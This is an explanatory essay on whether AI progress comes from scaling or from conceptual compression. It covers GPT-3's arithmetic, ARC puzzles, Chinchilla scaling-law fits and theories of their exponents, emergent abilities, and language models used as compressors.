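# Scaling and conceptual compression as explanations of AI progress, and what each predicts about generalisation

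## The two explanations and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced since the early 2010s mainly through neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Researchers agree that the advance is large but disagree about its source. According to the scaling explanation, performance gains come mainly from more data, larger networks and more computation. According to the compression explanation, the gains that carry over to new situations come from finding compact abstractions. Conceptual compression here means replacing many separate cases with a few variables and rules that still predict them. The two explanations lead to different expectations about how a system will perform in conditions unlike those it learned from, because broader training data helps only in the conditions it covers, while a rule may hold well beyond the cases that suggested it.

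Supporters of either explanation can cite a language model's results on addition as evidence. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text), on sums written as plain questions, each preceded by a few solved examples. The largest version got every two-digit sum right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. It had not simply memorised the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit problems. The search covered only two ways of writing each sum, so it could have missed some, though hardly enough to explain the score.

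GPT-3 solved 80.2% of three-digit addition problems, while the next-largest version, about a thirteenth of the size, solved under 10%, a gap that someone who favours scaling will cite as evidence. The wrong answers are better evidence for compression, its supporters will say, because the model often forgot to carry a one, which is a slip in a procedure rather than the kind of error a faulty lookup table would produce. But accuracy fell to about 25% at four digits and 9–10% at five, more than occasional slips would explain, since column addition works the same way at any length. Getting 80.2% of three-digit sums right implies roughly 93% accuracy per digit, which should give about 69% on five-digit sums. GPT-3 had learned something that generalised beyond its examples but fell well short of the general rule.

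The pattern persisted after GPT-3. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including leading ones from 2025, sums of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model except one that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Most of the errors were easy to identify. The model had either misaligned the two numbers or misjudged a borderline carry, where a column adds up to nine or ten. The carry errors looked independent, so that a sum with *n* borderline columns comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of an error at each. A roughly correct procedure behaves this way when it is executed unreliably. Bigger models generally did better, but Bie and colleagues doubt that scale alone will fix the problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a starker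 result for a much smaller model, whose accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers after extra training on arithmetic. The paper concludes that the training had produced local number structure without a rule for extending it.

### Training, loss and generalisation

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The training data are the examples the network learns from, and compute is the amount of calculation that learning takes. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop. The parameters start out random, the network makes predictions, a loss function scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the score. A language model needs no human to mark its answers, because the correct next word is already in the text.

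Training loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions during training. For a language model, it equals the average number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or a fragment of one), so the better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits the text takes. Developers can also use computation when someone gives the finished system a problem, for instance by having it reason at length or try many answers and choose among them. This is called test-time compute, and the scaling explanation includes it too.

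Researchers test whether a network has learned more than its examples by scoring it on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. Success on this test shows a modest form of generalisation, the ability to handle cases that differ from those in training. It is modest because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Giving a network longer sums than it was trained on is a mild shift. Another example is using a camera system in snow after training it on summer images.

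Coverage is the share of test cases that resemble something the system has already learned. It is high on ordinary held-out data, where a system with dense coverage and a system with the right rule can both score well. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two by their scores on that data.

### Sutton and the case for scale

The scaling explanation owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay on research strategy. Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. His reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as though the amount available to them will stay the same, so they try to improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains later plateau and the approach can hold back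 further progress.

Sutton's examples come from games, speech recognition and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and self-play brought similar success in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

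All of these cases compare knowledge that people built in with methods that search and learn. They don't show what the learning methods learned. A program that learned Go from self-play may have found compact concepts or an enormous number of special cases, and Sutton's argument holds either way. He writes that he wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", which allows for abstractions that a machine finds for itself. He also concedes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, including convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

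Still, Sutton holds in the essay that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. If he is right, we would expect a capable network to be large and messy inside.

Later writers turned the lesson into a hypothesis about models, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split in two. The weak version is that error on held-out data falls along a predictable curve as compute grows. The strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider the weak version testable but rather uninteresting by itself, since nobody would care about the curve if it had no connection with abilities. They consider the strong version unfalsifiable, because it doesn't include a prediction of which ability will appear or when. For example, researchers could not use GPT-3's loss curve to predict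 the size at which the model would start to add three-digit numbers correctly. The suddenness may also be partly due to the scoring, since other researchers found that the jump in GPT models' arithmetic smoothed out once they gave credit for nearly correct digits.

### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell on doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on complexity science, which studies how large collections of parts come to behave in orderly ways. Its central concept is the effective theory, a description that uses a few coarse variables to predict a system without reference to its fine detail. Predicting a fluid from its molecules would require tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure instead. Moving from the molecules to the bulk quantities is called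 coarse-graining. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, which means that someone who knows the bulk quantities gains nothing useful for the prediction by learning about the molecules. Good coarse concepts also apply across fields. The inverse square law, for example, describes gravity and, by analogy, electrostatics and acoustics.

They then summarise conceptual compression as "more with less" and scaling as "more with more". A mathematician does more with less, accounting for more and more phenomena with a modest set of ideas. In "more with more", the set of ideas has to grow along with the phenomena. A gifted mathematician may well be poor at sums, while a pocket calculator contains many efficient routines but cannot detect that one resembles another or rework one into something new.

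Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A network has an emergent capability when it succeeds at a task using new coarse-grained representations formed inside it. Emergent intelligence is the internal use of such representations to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. They argue that language models show emergent capability at best. They do not accept the jump in three-digit addition scores from 8% to 80% as sufficient evidence of emergence. Researchers would first have to find coarse-grained representations inside the network and show that the network uses them.

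That demand for internal evidence seems right, but it applies to both sides. Without such evidence, nobody can say that GPT-3 *lacked* a compact rule either. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Part of it concerns how to define "intelligence", which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model will cope with next year's data. The paper also ties intelligence to speed and low energy use. But a network could contain a very compact rule and still be slow and use a lot of energy, so inefficiency is poor evidence that abstractions are missing. The paper describes emergent intelligence in language models as unproven, which is more careful than calling it absent. It also mentions one contrary result, in which networks trained on language extrapolated the course of dynamical systems with no further training.

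### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already given a reason to distrust scores. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task they know in advance, and the purchase reveals nothing about how the system would handle another task. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with and what it has experienced. Schematically, each task contributes

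skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to an average over the whole range. Priors are the relevant information in the system before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it receives along the way. Two systems with the same score and the same priors can differ enormously on this measure, if one needed a thousand examples and the other three.

Generalisation difficulty is H(*B* | *A*) ÷ H(*B*), where *A* is the shortest program that performs best on the training situations and *B* is the shortest that does well enough on the test. H(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*, and H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *t*. The difficulty is zero when the simplest solution to the training cases already solves the test. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the formula is more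 useful for designing tests than for measuring difficulty. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it, a doubt that matters little to the dispute over scaling.

Chollet himself gives a warning that is more awkward for the compression explanation. The shortest program that fits past data can discard exactly the information needed for new cases. Suppose a program learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". A very short rule fits both, namely that everything above zero is true. But the rule fails on a new point, −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded.

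Chollet built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (later ARC-AGI). Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, working out its height and width and getting every cell correct. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver counts the shapes and picks the most common one. The rules draw only on concepts that people seem to have from early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

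ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but requires more steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the format with interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player gets no instructions or stated goal, has to work out both by acting, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. The designers also used compression to check that the games were different enough. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

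### Two routes to the same score

A system can score well even on a private puzzle set without finding abstractions. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on millions of them, until most test puzzles are close to something familiar. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to ARC, notes more generally that systems can reach the same score by very different routes. It borrows the slogans of Krakauer and colleagues and compares the routes roughly as follows.

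| | "More with more" (scaling) | "More with less" (compression) |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | More samples, compute and data; larger ensembles of models | Effective theories that leave out irrelevant detail |
| What transfers | Surface regularities; coverage of families of tasks | Structural principles that carry over by analogy |
| Typical failure | Cliff-like breakdown when tasks need more steps or the data shift | Graceful degradation, with errors that reveal which piece is missing |

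Experiments can check only the row on failure. Vahdati and colleagues' evidence for the cliff is the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, where the average solution grew from 1.3 steps to 2.7 and every kind of system did worse. Any solver would do somewhat worse on longer solutions. If the number of steps doubles and each can go wrong independently, the success rate is squared, so 80% becomes 64%. The drops in the survey were steeper, so compounding errors cannot be the full explanation, although the largest models fell much less than the small ones. The survey's evidence for graceful degradation comes almost entirely from human solvers.

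A compact rule need not fail gently, either. Chollet's "everything above zero" is very compact, and it gives a flatly wrong answer at −0.1. The addition results also fit the table badly. Heavily scaled models missed carries, an error that reveals a missing piece, whereas the table suggests that such models would break down without clues of this kind.

### Three questions that run together

People who argue about scale and abstraction are often answering different questions. The first is why one model beats another. GPT-3's two largest versions differed by more than 70 percentage points on three-digit sums, and the obvious explanation is size. The second, which Sutton addresses, is why the field advanced over several decades. The falling price of computation must be a large part of that explanation, whatever happens inside the networks. The third, which interests Chollet and Krakauer and colleagues,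 is why a particular model succeeds on a case unlike any it has seen. Neither model size nor the history of the field settles that question.

A person can give a scaling answer to the first two questions and a compression answer to the last. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find that many machine learning scientists do roughly this. Under what they call the compression hypothesis, a model cannot keep improving on unseen data by memorising, so training to lower its loss pushes it towards denser summaries of the regularities in the data. Scale would then be the means of producing abstraction. They add that critics dispute the mathematical argument that simplicity leads to good generalisation.

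The two explanations conflict over what a larger model gains on unfamiliar cases. It may mostly gain a denser set of learned examples, so that fewer new cases are far from a learned one. The benefit should then disappear for cases far from every learned example. Or the model may gain rules that still work for those cases.

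## How more data, parameters and compute lower error

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. Researchers find one by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results. The usual curve for language models is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that come out of the fit. Compute needs no term of its own, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

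E is the loss that would remain if the network and the data were both unlimited. It remains because a sentence can usually continue in several sensible ways, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor divides its term by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. If the exponent is one third, halving a term takes eight times as many parameters or tokens.

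Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, so the training loss measures how well they predict new text. A falling loss is therefore evidence of generalisation, but only to new text that resembles the training data.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the later refits

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models and advised developers to use most of any extra compute on a bigger network. The online explainer *scaling laws* gives their rule as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and C is compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would make the network about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that network size and training text should grow at the same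 rate, so that each would increase tenfold with a hundred times the compute. They then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula given earlier in this section is now known as the Chinchilla law.

Much of the disagreement came from experimental details. Another explainer, *Scaling Laws*, points to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step the training algorithm takes at each stage. Kaplan's team used one fixed schedule, suited to about 130 billion tokens, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been. The teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a finding by Pearce and Song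 that including the embedding parameters raises the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, adds that the early fits assumed a loss floor of zero, which also biased the exponents.

Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Their paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The faulty fit implied that developers should use around 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla.

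### A worked example

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the law becomes

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and then another with ten times as much of both.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
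|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.357 | 0.160 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.356 | 0.153 |
| Total loss | 2.53 | 2.13 |

The second model takes a hundred times as much compute as the first, and its loss is 0.40 nats lower. The geometric mean probability given to the correct next token rises from 8% to 12%, while the loss floor corresponds to about 16%. Another tenfold increase in both parameters and data would lower the loss by only 0.18 nats.

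Increasing only the parameters or only the data soon stops reducing the loss much. A network of unlimited size trained on the original 20 billion tokens would still have a loss of 2.17, higher than the second model's.

Hoffmann's original, unrounded constants give 2.53 and 2.11 for the same two models, almost the same as the refit, but they put the floor at 1.69 instead of 1.82. Two sets of constants can therefore give similar predictions for models that people have trained and different predictions for models far beyond that scale.

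### How far the curve extends

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on four published sets of training runs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to each set in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of the spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the best possible. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, because on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold. The factors are so large partly because the curve is nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

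The Chinchilla law may also have the wrong form. Because it adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined, and that the Chinchilla law is off by several percent when a small model sees a great deal of text or a large one sees very little. Kaplan's original formula did include such an interaction. Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power *k*. On their own training runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, it cut the corresponding error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

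*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce them, and that differences in set-up and fitting can change the conclusions. Still, Liu recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It seems well established that loss falls smoothly with scale, but the exact constants seem uncertain. If a theory matches a measured exponent to two decimal places, the match may therefore be an accident of how the curve was fitted.

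### Patches on a surface

One explanation of the power law is geometric. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. The photographs therefore lie close to a surface with few dimensions inside a space with a million. If a network covers that surface with small patches and fits a simple function on each, more parameters allow more and smaller patches.

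The number of dimensions determines how quickly adding patches reduces error. Halving the width of every patch takes four times as many patches on a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. With N patches on a surface of dimension *d*, the width of each patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to each patch of a smooth curved function, its error grows with the square of the width, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), a formula that Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020.

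An exponent of 0.3478 would imply a surface of about 11.5 dimensions, close to the estimates of about 10 for language that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*. The match is weak evidence, because the 4 in the formula depends on the flat pieces and the dimension of language is hard to measure.

This account fits the scaling explanation best. With more patches, a new case is more likely to fall near something the network has learned, so the improvement comes from wider coverage. The surface is a compact structure, since it replaces a million coordinates with a handful, but the network need not have found a rule for how the function continues from one patch to the next.

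### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful in almost every sentence and others only rarely, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

Suppose the frequency of the *k*th most often needed skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that each skill takes up about the same number of parameters and lowers the loss by about the same amount wherever it applies. A network with room for *n* skills will learn the *n* most frequent ones. Its remaining loss comes from all the others, whose frequencies add up to something proportional to 1/n^α. So the loss falls as a power of the network's size, because the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If α is one third, the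 network must learn eight times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

Data also limits how many skills a network can learn, because the network needs some minimum number of examples of each one. Collecting enough examples of rare skills takes so much text that the data exponent should be smaller than the size exponent α. In the simplest version of the theory, it is α/(1 + α). With the refitted size exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of about 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37. Hoffmann's faulty constants came much closer to the prediction.

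Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on toy problems. In one, the network received a string of bits and a code for the subtask, and had to output whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The network learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The researchers also grouped a language model's predictions by which parameter changes would improve them. One group contained predictions that continued a numbered sequence.

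These examples show why the quanta hypothesis fits only partly on either side. Continuing a numbered sequence takes the small rule of adding one. The odd-or-even subtask also takes a small rule, and a network that learned it can ignore the irrelevant bits in strings it has never seen. A network built this way would contain a lot of compact structure, but as a very long list of separate rules, which Krakauer and colleagues would call "more with more". The theory doesn't require a skill to be a rule, however. Remembering the capital of Mongolia would also count as a quantum, and the arithmetic of the power law is the same for a million facts as for a million procedures.

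A related account explains lower error in terms of directions in which the data vary, rather than skills. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes data whose variation along successive directions shrinks as a power law. A larger network trained on more examples captures more of these directions, so the loss also falls as a power law.

### Features that share dimensions

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that error can follow a power law even if the data doesn't. A language model represents each token as a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the network's width. It represents a feature, such as "this word is a verb" or "this text is about chemistry", as a direction in *m*-dimensional space. Only *m* directions can be at right angles to one another, and language has many more useful features than that. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition, and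 when the network reads one feature it also picks up a little of the others.

The average squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. Liu reports that the overlaps between token representations in real language models shrink with width as predicted, with no sign of levelling off.

Liu and colleagues found that the layers of a language model mostly make similar small corrections instead of building on one another in stages. Adding layers therefore reduces error much as averaging more measurements does, and depth also contributes a loss proportional to one over the number of layers. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times as many parameters. When the two grow in proportion, their contributions to the loss both fall as N^(−1/3), close to the measured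 exponent. The third contribution comes from the softmax, the final step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model approaches a confident and correct prediction, the signal it learns from weakens, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time.

Liu fitted the theory to the Chinchilla runs and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth; the theory predicts 1 for both. The exponent for data was 0.30 ± 0.01, about three standard errors below the predicted one third. Liu argues that the amount of data is only a rough stand-in for training time, and that the exponent is close to one third in models whose training time is known.

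On this account, a larger network may represent the same features as a smaller one, but with less interference. Liu compares skill-by-skill learning to filling a basket with bricks until it is full, and a language model to a bottle that holds every kind of gas at once. Packing many features into few dimensions is a form of compression, but it is closer to efficient storage than to conceptual compression. The 1/m law would hold whether the features were general concepts or trivial details.

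Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this to the hypothesis that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that changing the data or the architecture changes only the constants A and B. They also argue that developers who have enough varied, good-quality text could keep lowering the loss by training for longer, without finding more. If so, some of the gain from scale has little to do with coverage.

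Published results collected in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) offer a rough check. If the exponents for size and data are both one third, the best network size should grow as compute to the power 0.5. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 on three different collections of text, which suggests that the data matter. Four architectures trained on DNA sequences gave values from 0.39 to 0.55, which suggests that the architecture matters too, and that would be hard to explain with a theory based only on the data. However, all these figures come from a fitting method that the paper criticises as systematically biased. The mechanisms could also operate together, with interference limiting how well a network uses its skills and frequency determining which ones it learns. At present, the exponents alone can't show which mechanisms are responsible.

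### Compressing the data to beat the power law

Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, the low end of the range Wang and colleagues give for language models, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. They also estimate that a child hears only about 100 million words by the age of ten, about ten thousand times fewer than the number of tokens used to train a large model. They prove that the same performance is possible in principle with a much smaller dataset or network.

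The proof relies on the fact that shuffling the training examples leaves the average loss unchanged, as does swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections. If the loss is also a smooth function of the examples, it depends almost entirely on their moments, which are the averages of their coordinates, of products of two coordinates, of products of three, and so on. The method replaces a cluster of similar examples with a few of its members, weighted so that the moments stay the same, and repeats this until the dataset is small enough.

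A dataset of *d* examples can be shrunk to a number as small as a power of log *d*. The loss falls faster than any power law as that smaller number grows. In a test on a simple function, a network trained on 1,000 weighted examples learned almost exactly as it would have from the original 10,000, while one trained on 1,000 examples picked at random did much worse. In other tests, shrinking *d* examples or neurons to about 16√*d* roughly doubled the scaling exponent.

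The theorem assumes that the function is smooth and that each example consists of a fixed, fairly small number of coordinates. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Matching moments up to the fifth order takes at most 56 weighted points per cluster if each example has three coordinates. The limit rises to 3,003 for ten coordinates and to more than eight trillion for a thousand. Wang and colleagues hope that the low effective dimension of language will help, but concede that their algorithm is too slow and uses too much memory in high dimensions.

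The method starts from the full dataset, so someone still has to collect all *d* examples before compressing them. It preserves what a network would have learned from the full dataset, including any mistakes, but does not find a rule behind the examples. The result shows that the power law is not a fundamental limit on how compact a dataset or network can be, but it does not show that a compressed model would perform any better on unfamiliar cases.

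### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens are unrelated to any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on adding long numbers, and a model that learns to add lowers its loss on those tokens from 3 nats to zero. The average falls by 0.00003 nats. Liu's fit to the Chinchilla runs has a typical error of 0.4%, or about 0.01 nats, which is more than 300 times as large. A model could therefore gain or lose the ability to add long numbers without a visible change in the loss curve.

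In 2022 Wei and colleagues described as "emergent" those abilities that smaller models lacked, larger models had, and nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how the tests are scored. If a problem has 20 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 12% of such problems. At 95% per step it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. On one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues traced most of the reported jumps to two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

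Their argument explains a lot, but perhaps not everything. If the errors in the three digits were independent, accuracy per digit on three-digit sums rose from at most 46% in the smaller version of GPT-3 to about 93% in the larger one. That is a smaller jump than the one in the share of sums answered correctly, but it is still not gradual. But the two versions were far apart in size and OpenAI tested nothing in between, so accuracy may have risen steadily across that gap. In 2024, Du and colleagues added evidence for real thresholds when they found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that gave partial credit.

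The quanta hypothesis shows how both sides could be partly right. If a network learns thousands of skills, each abruptly but at different times, its average loss falls smoothly. During that smooth decline, scores would jump on a test that depends on one skill and rise steadily on a test that draws on many.

Models can also differ in which abilities they gain as error falls. In the quanta picture, a network learns skills in an order that depends on how often the training text uses them, and developers choose that text. Adding more worked arithmetic would make a network learn addition earlier, so a small model trained on that mixture might add better than a larger model trained on ordinary web pages. To find out whether a model can add, or at what size it will start to, researchers have to train models of several sizes on the data mixture they intend to use and test them on addition, giving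 partial credit.

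## What it means for a model to compress its data

Writers on neural networks use "compression" in three senses, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. In the first, the model predicts the data so well that anyone who has the model can write the data down in few bits, which means the data has a short code length. In the second, the model itself can be written down in few bits, which means it has a short description length. The third, conceptual compression, requires variables that people could name.

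A model can compress in one sense without compressing in the others. A complete lookup table reduces the code length of its data to zero because it contains every answer, but the table is as long as the data. A very short computer program can still be so tangled that nobody could say what its variables stand for.

### Predicting a text and encoding it

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text to a receiver, and both have the same language model. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half, three bits for an eighth and about ten for a thousandth. The average number of bits per token is the training loss, measured in bits, so training a language model means training a compressor.

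Arithmetic coding compresses data to almost exactly this number of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible letter, each as wide as the probability the model gives that letter. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and takes the interval from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that interval in the same way, using the model's predictions for the letter after "A". "I" has a probability of 0.6 there and takes the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters the remaining interval is narrow, and the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify it. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions, and recovers each letter by checking which interval contains the encoded number.

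The width of the final stretch is the product of the letters' probabilities. Picking out a stretch of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits, so the total is the sum of the bits needed for each letter. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, the size of the compressed text then depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are.

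A scaling law therefore also describes how compression improves with scale. In the earlier Chinchilla example, increasing compute a hundredfold shortened the code from 3.65 to 3.07 bits per token, with a floor of 2.62.

### Code length and benchmark scores

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, which was trained almost entirely on text, to compress small patches of photographs and clips of recorded speech. It shrank the images to less than half their raw size (reported in the paper as both 43.4% and 48.0%), while PNG, a standard image format, shrank them to 58.5%. It also compressed the speech more than FLAC, a format designed for audio. The network's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it must have picked up the regularities of each sample from the part it had already processed.

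A much smaller network in the same study was trained only on Wikipedia. It compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its size, better than any of the standard programs, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. The code becomes longer than the original when a model assigns very low probabilities to what actually comes next. A short code on one source therefore doesn't guarantee a short code on another. The two networks differed greatly in both size and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these differences made Chinchilla more adaptable.

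Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress text better also score better on tests. They compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they gathered about 100 million characters of matching text, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93. A model's score typically lay about three percentage points from the line.

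The linear relationship depended on measuring compression on text similar to the test material. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between mathematics scores and compression of ordinary web pages. Three models from the Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than expected from their compression, and the researchers left them out of the fit after finding signs that they had trained on benchmark questions. The study covered only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Much of the ability of frontier models now comes from that later training.

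The result is good evidence that code length tracks ability among models built in broadly similar ways, but it doesn't favour either explanation of progress. Larger models trained on more text had shorter codes and higher scores, which both explanations predict.

A later experiment with chess shows that the link can fail when the training data differ. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained networks on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. The position-first format is harder to predict, because the network has to infer how the game could have reached that position. Its loss was therefore higher, and a comparison of code lengths would have favoured the moves-first networks. After some further training on new tasks, the two kinds of network did equally well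 at chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

### Charging for the model

So far the receiver has had the model for free. If the sender has to transmit it too, the total becomes

description length of the model + code length of the data given the model.

A two-part code describes a model, then uses that model to describe the data. The minimum description length principle recommends the model that makes the two parts shortest in total. This is a version of Occam's razor, since it favours a more complex model only if the extra complexity shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. CompressARC, a small system for solving ARC puzzles, searches directly for short descriptions of this kind.

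Large networks seem to do terribly by this standard. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of news articles from 2026 with models released the year before. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits for each byte of text, against 2.47 for a good conventional program. Counting its parameters, at one byte each, raised the figure to 4,801 bits per byte, about 600 times the size of the uncompressed text. Greene estimates that the model would compress better than the conventional program only on at least about 2.9 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues had found the same effect, and concluded that every dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more to the total size than they save.

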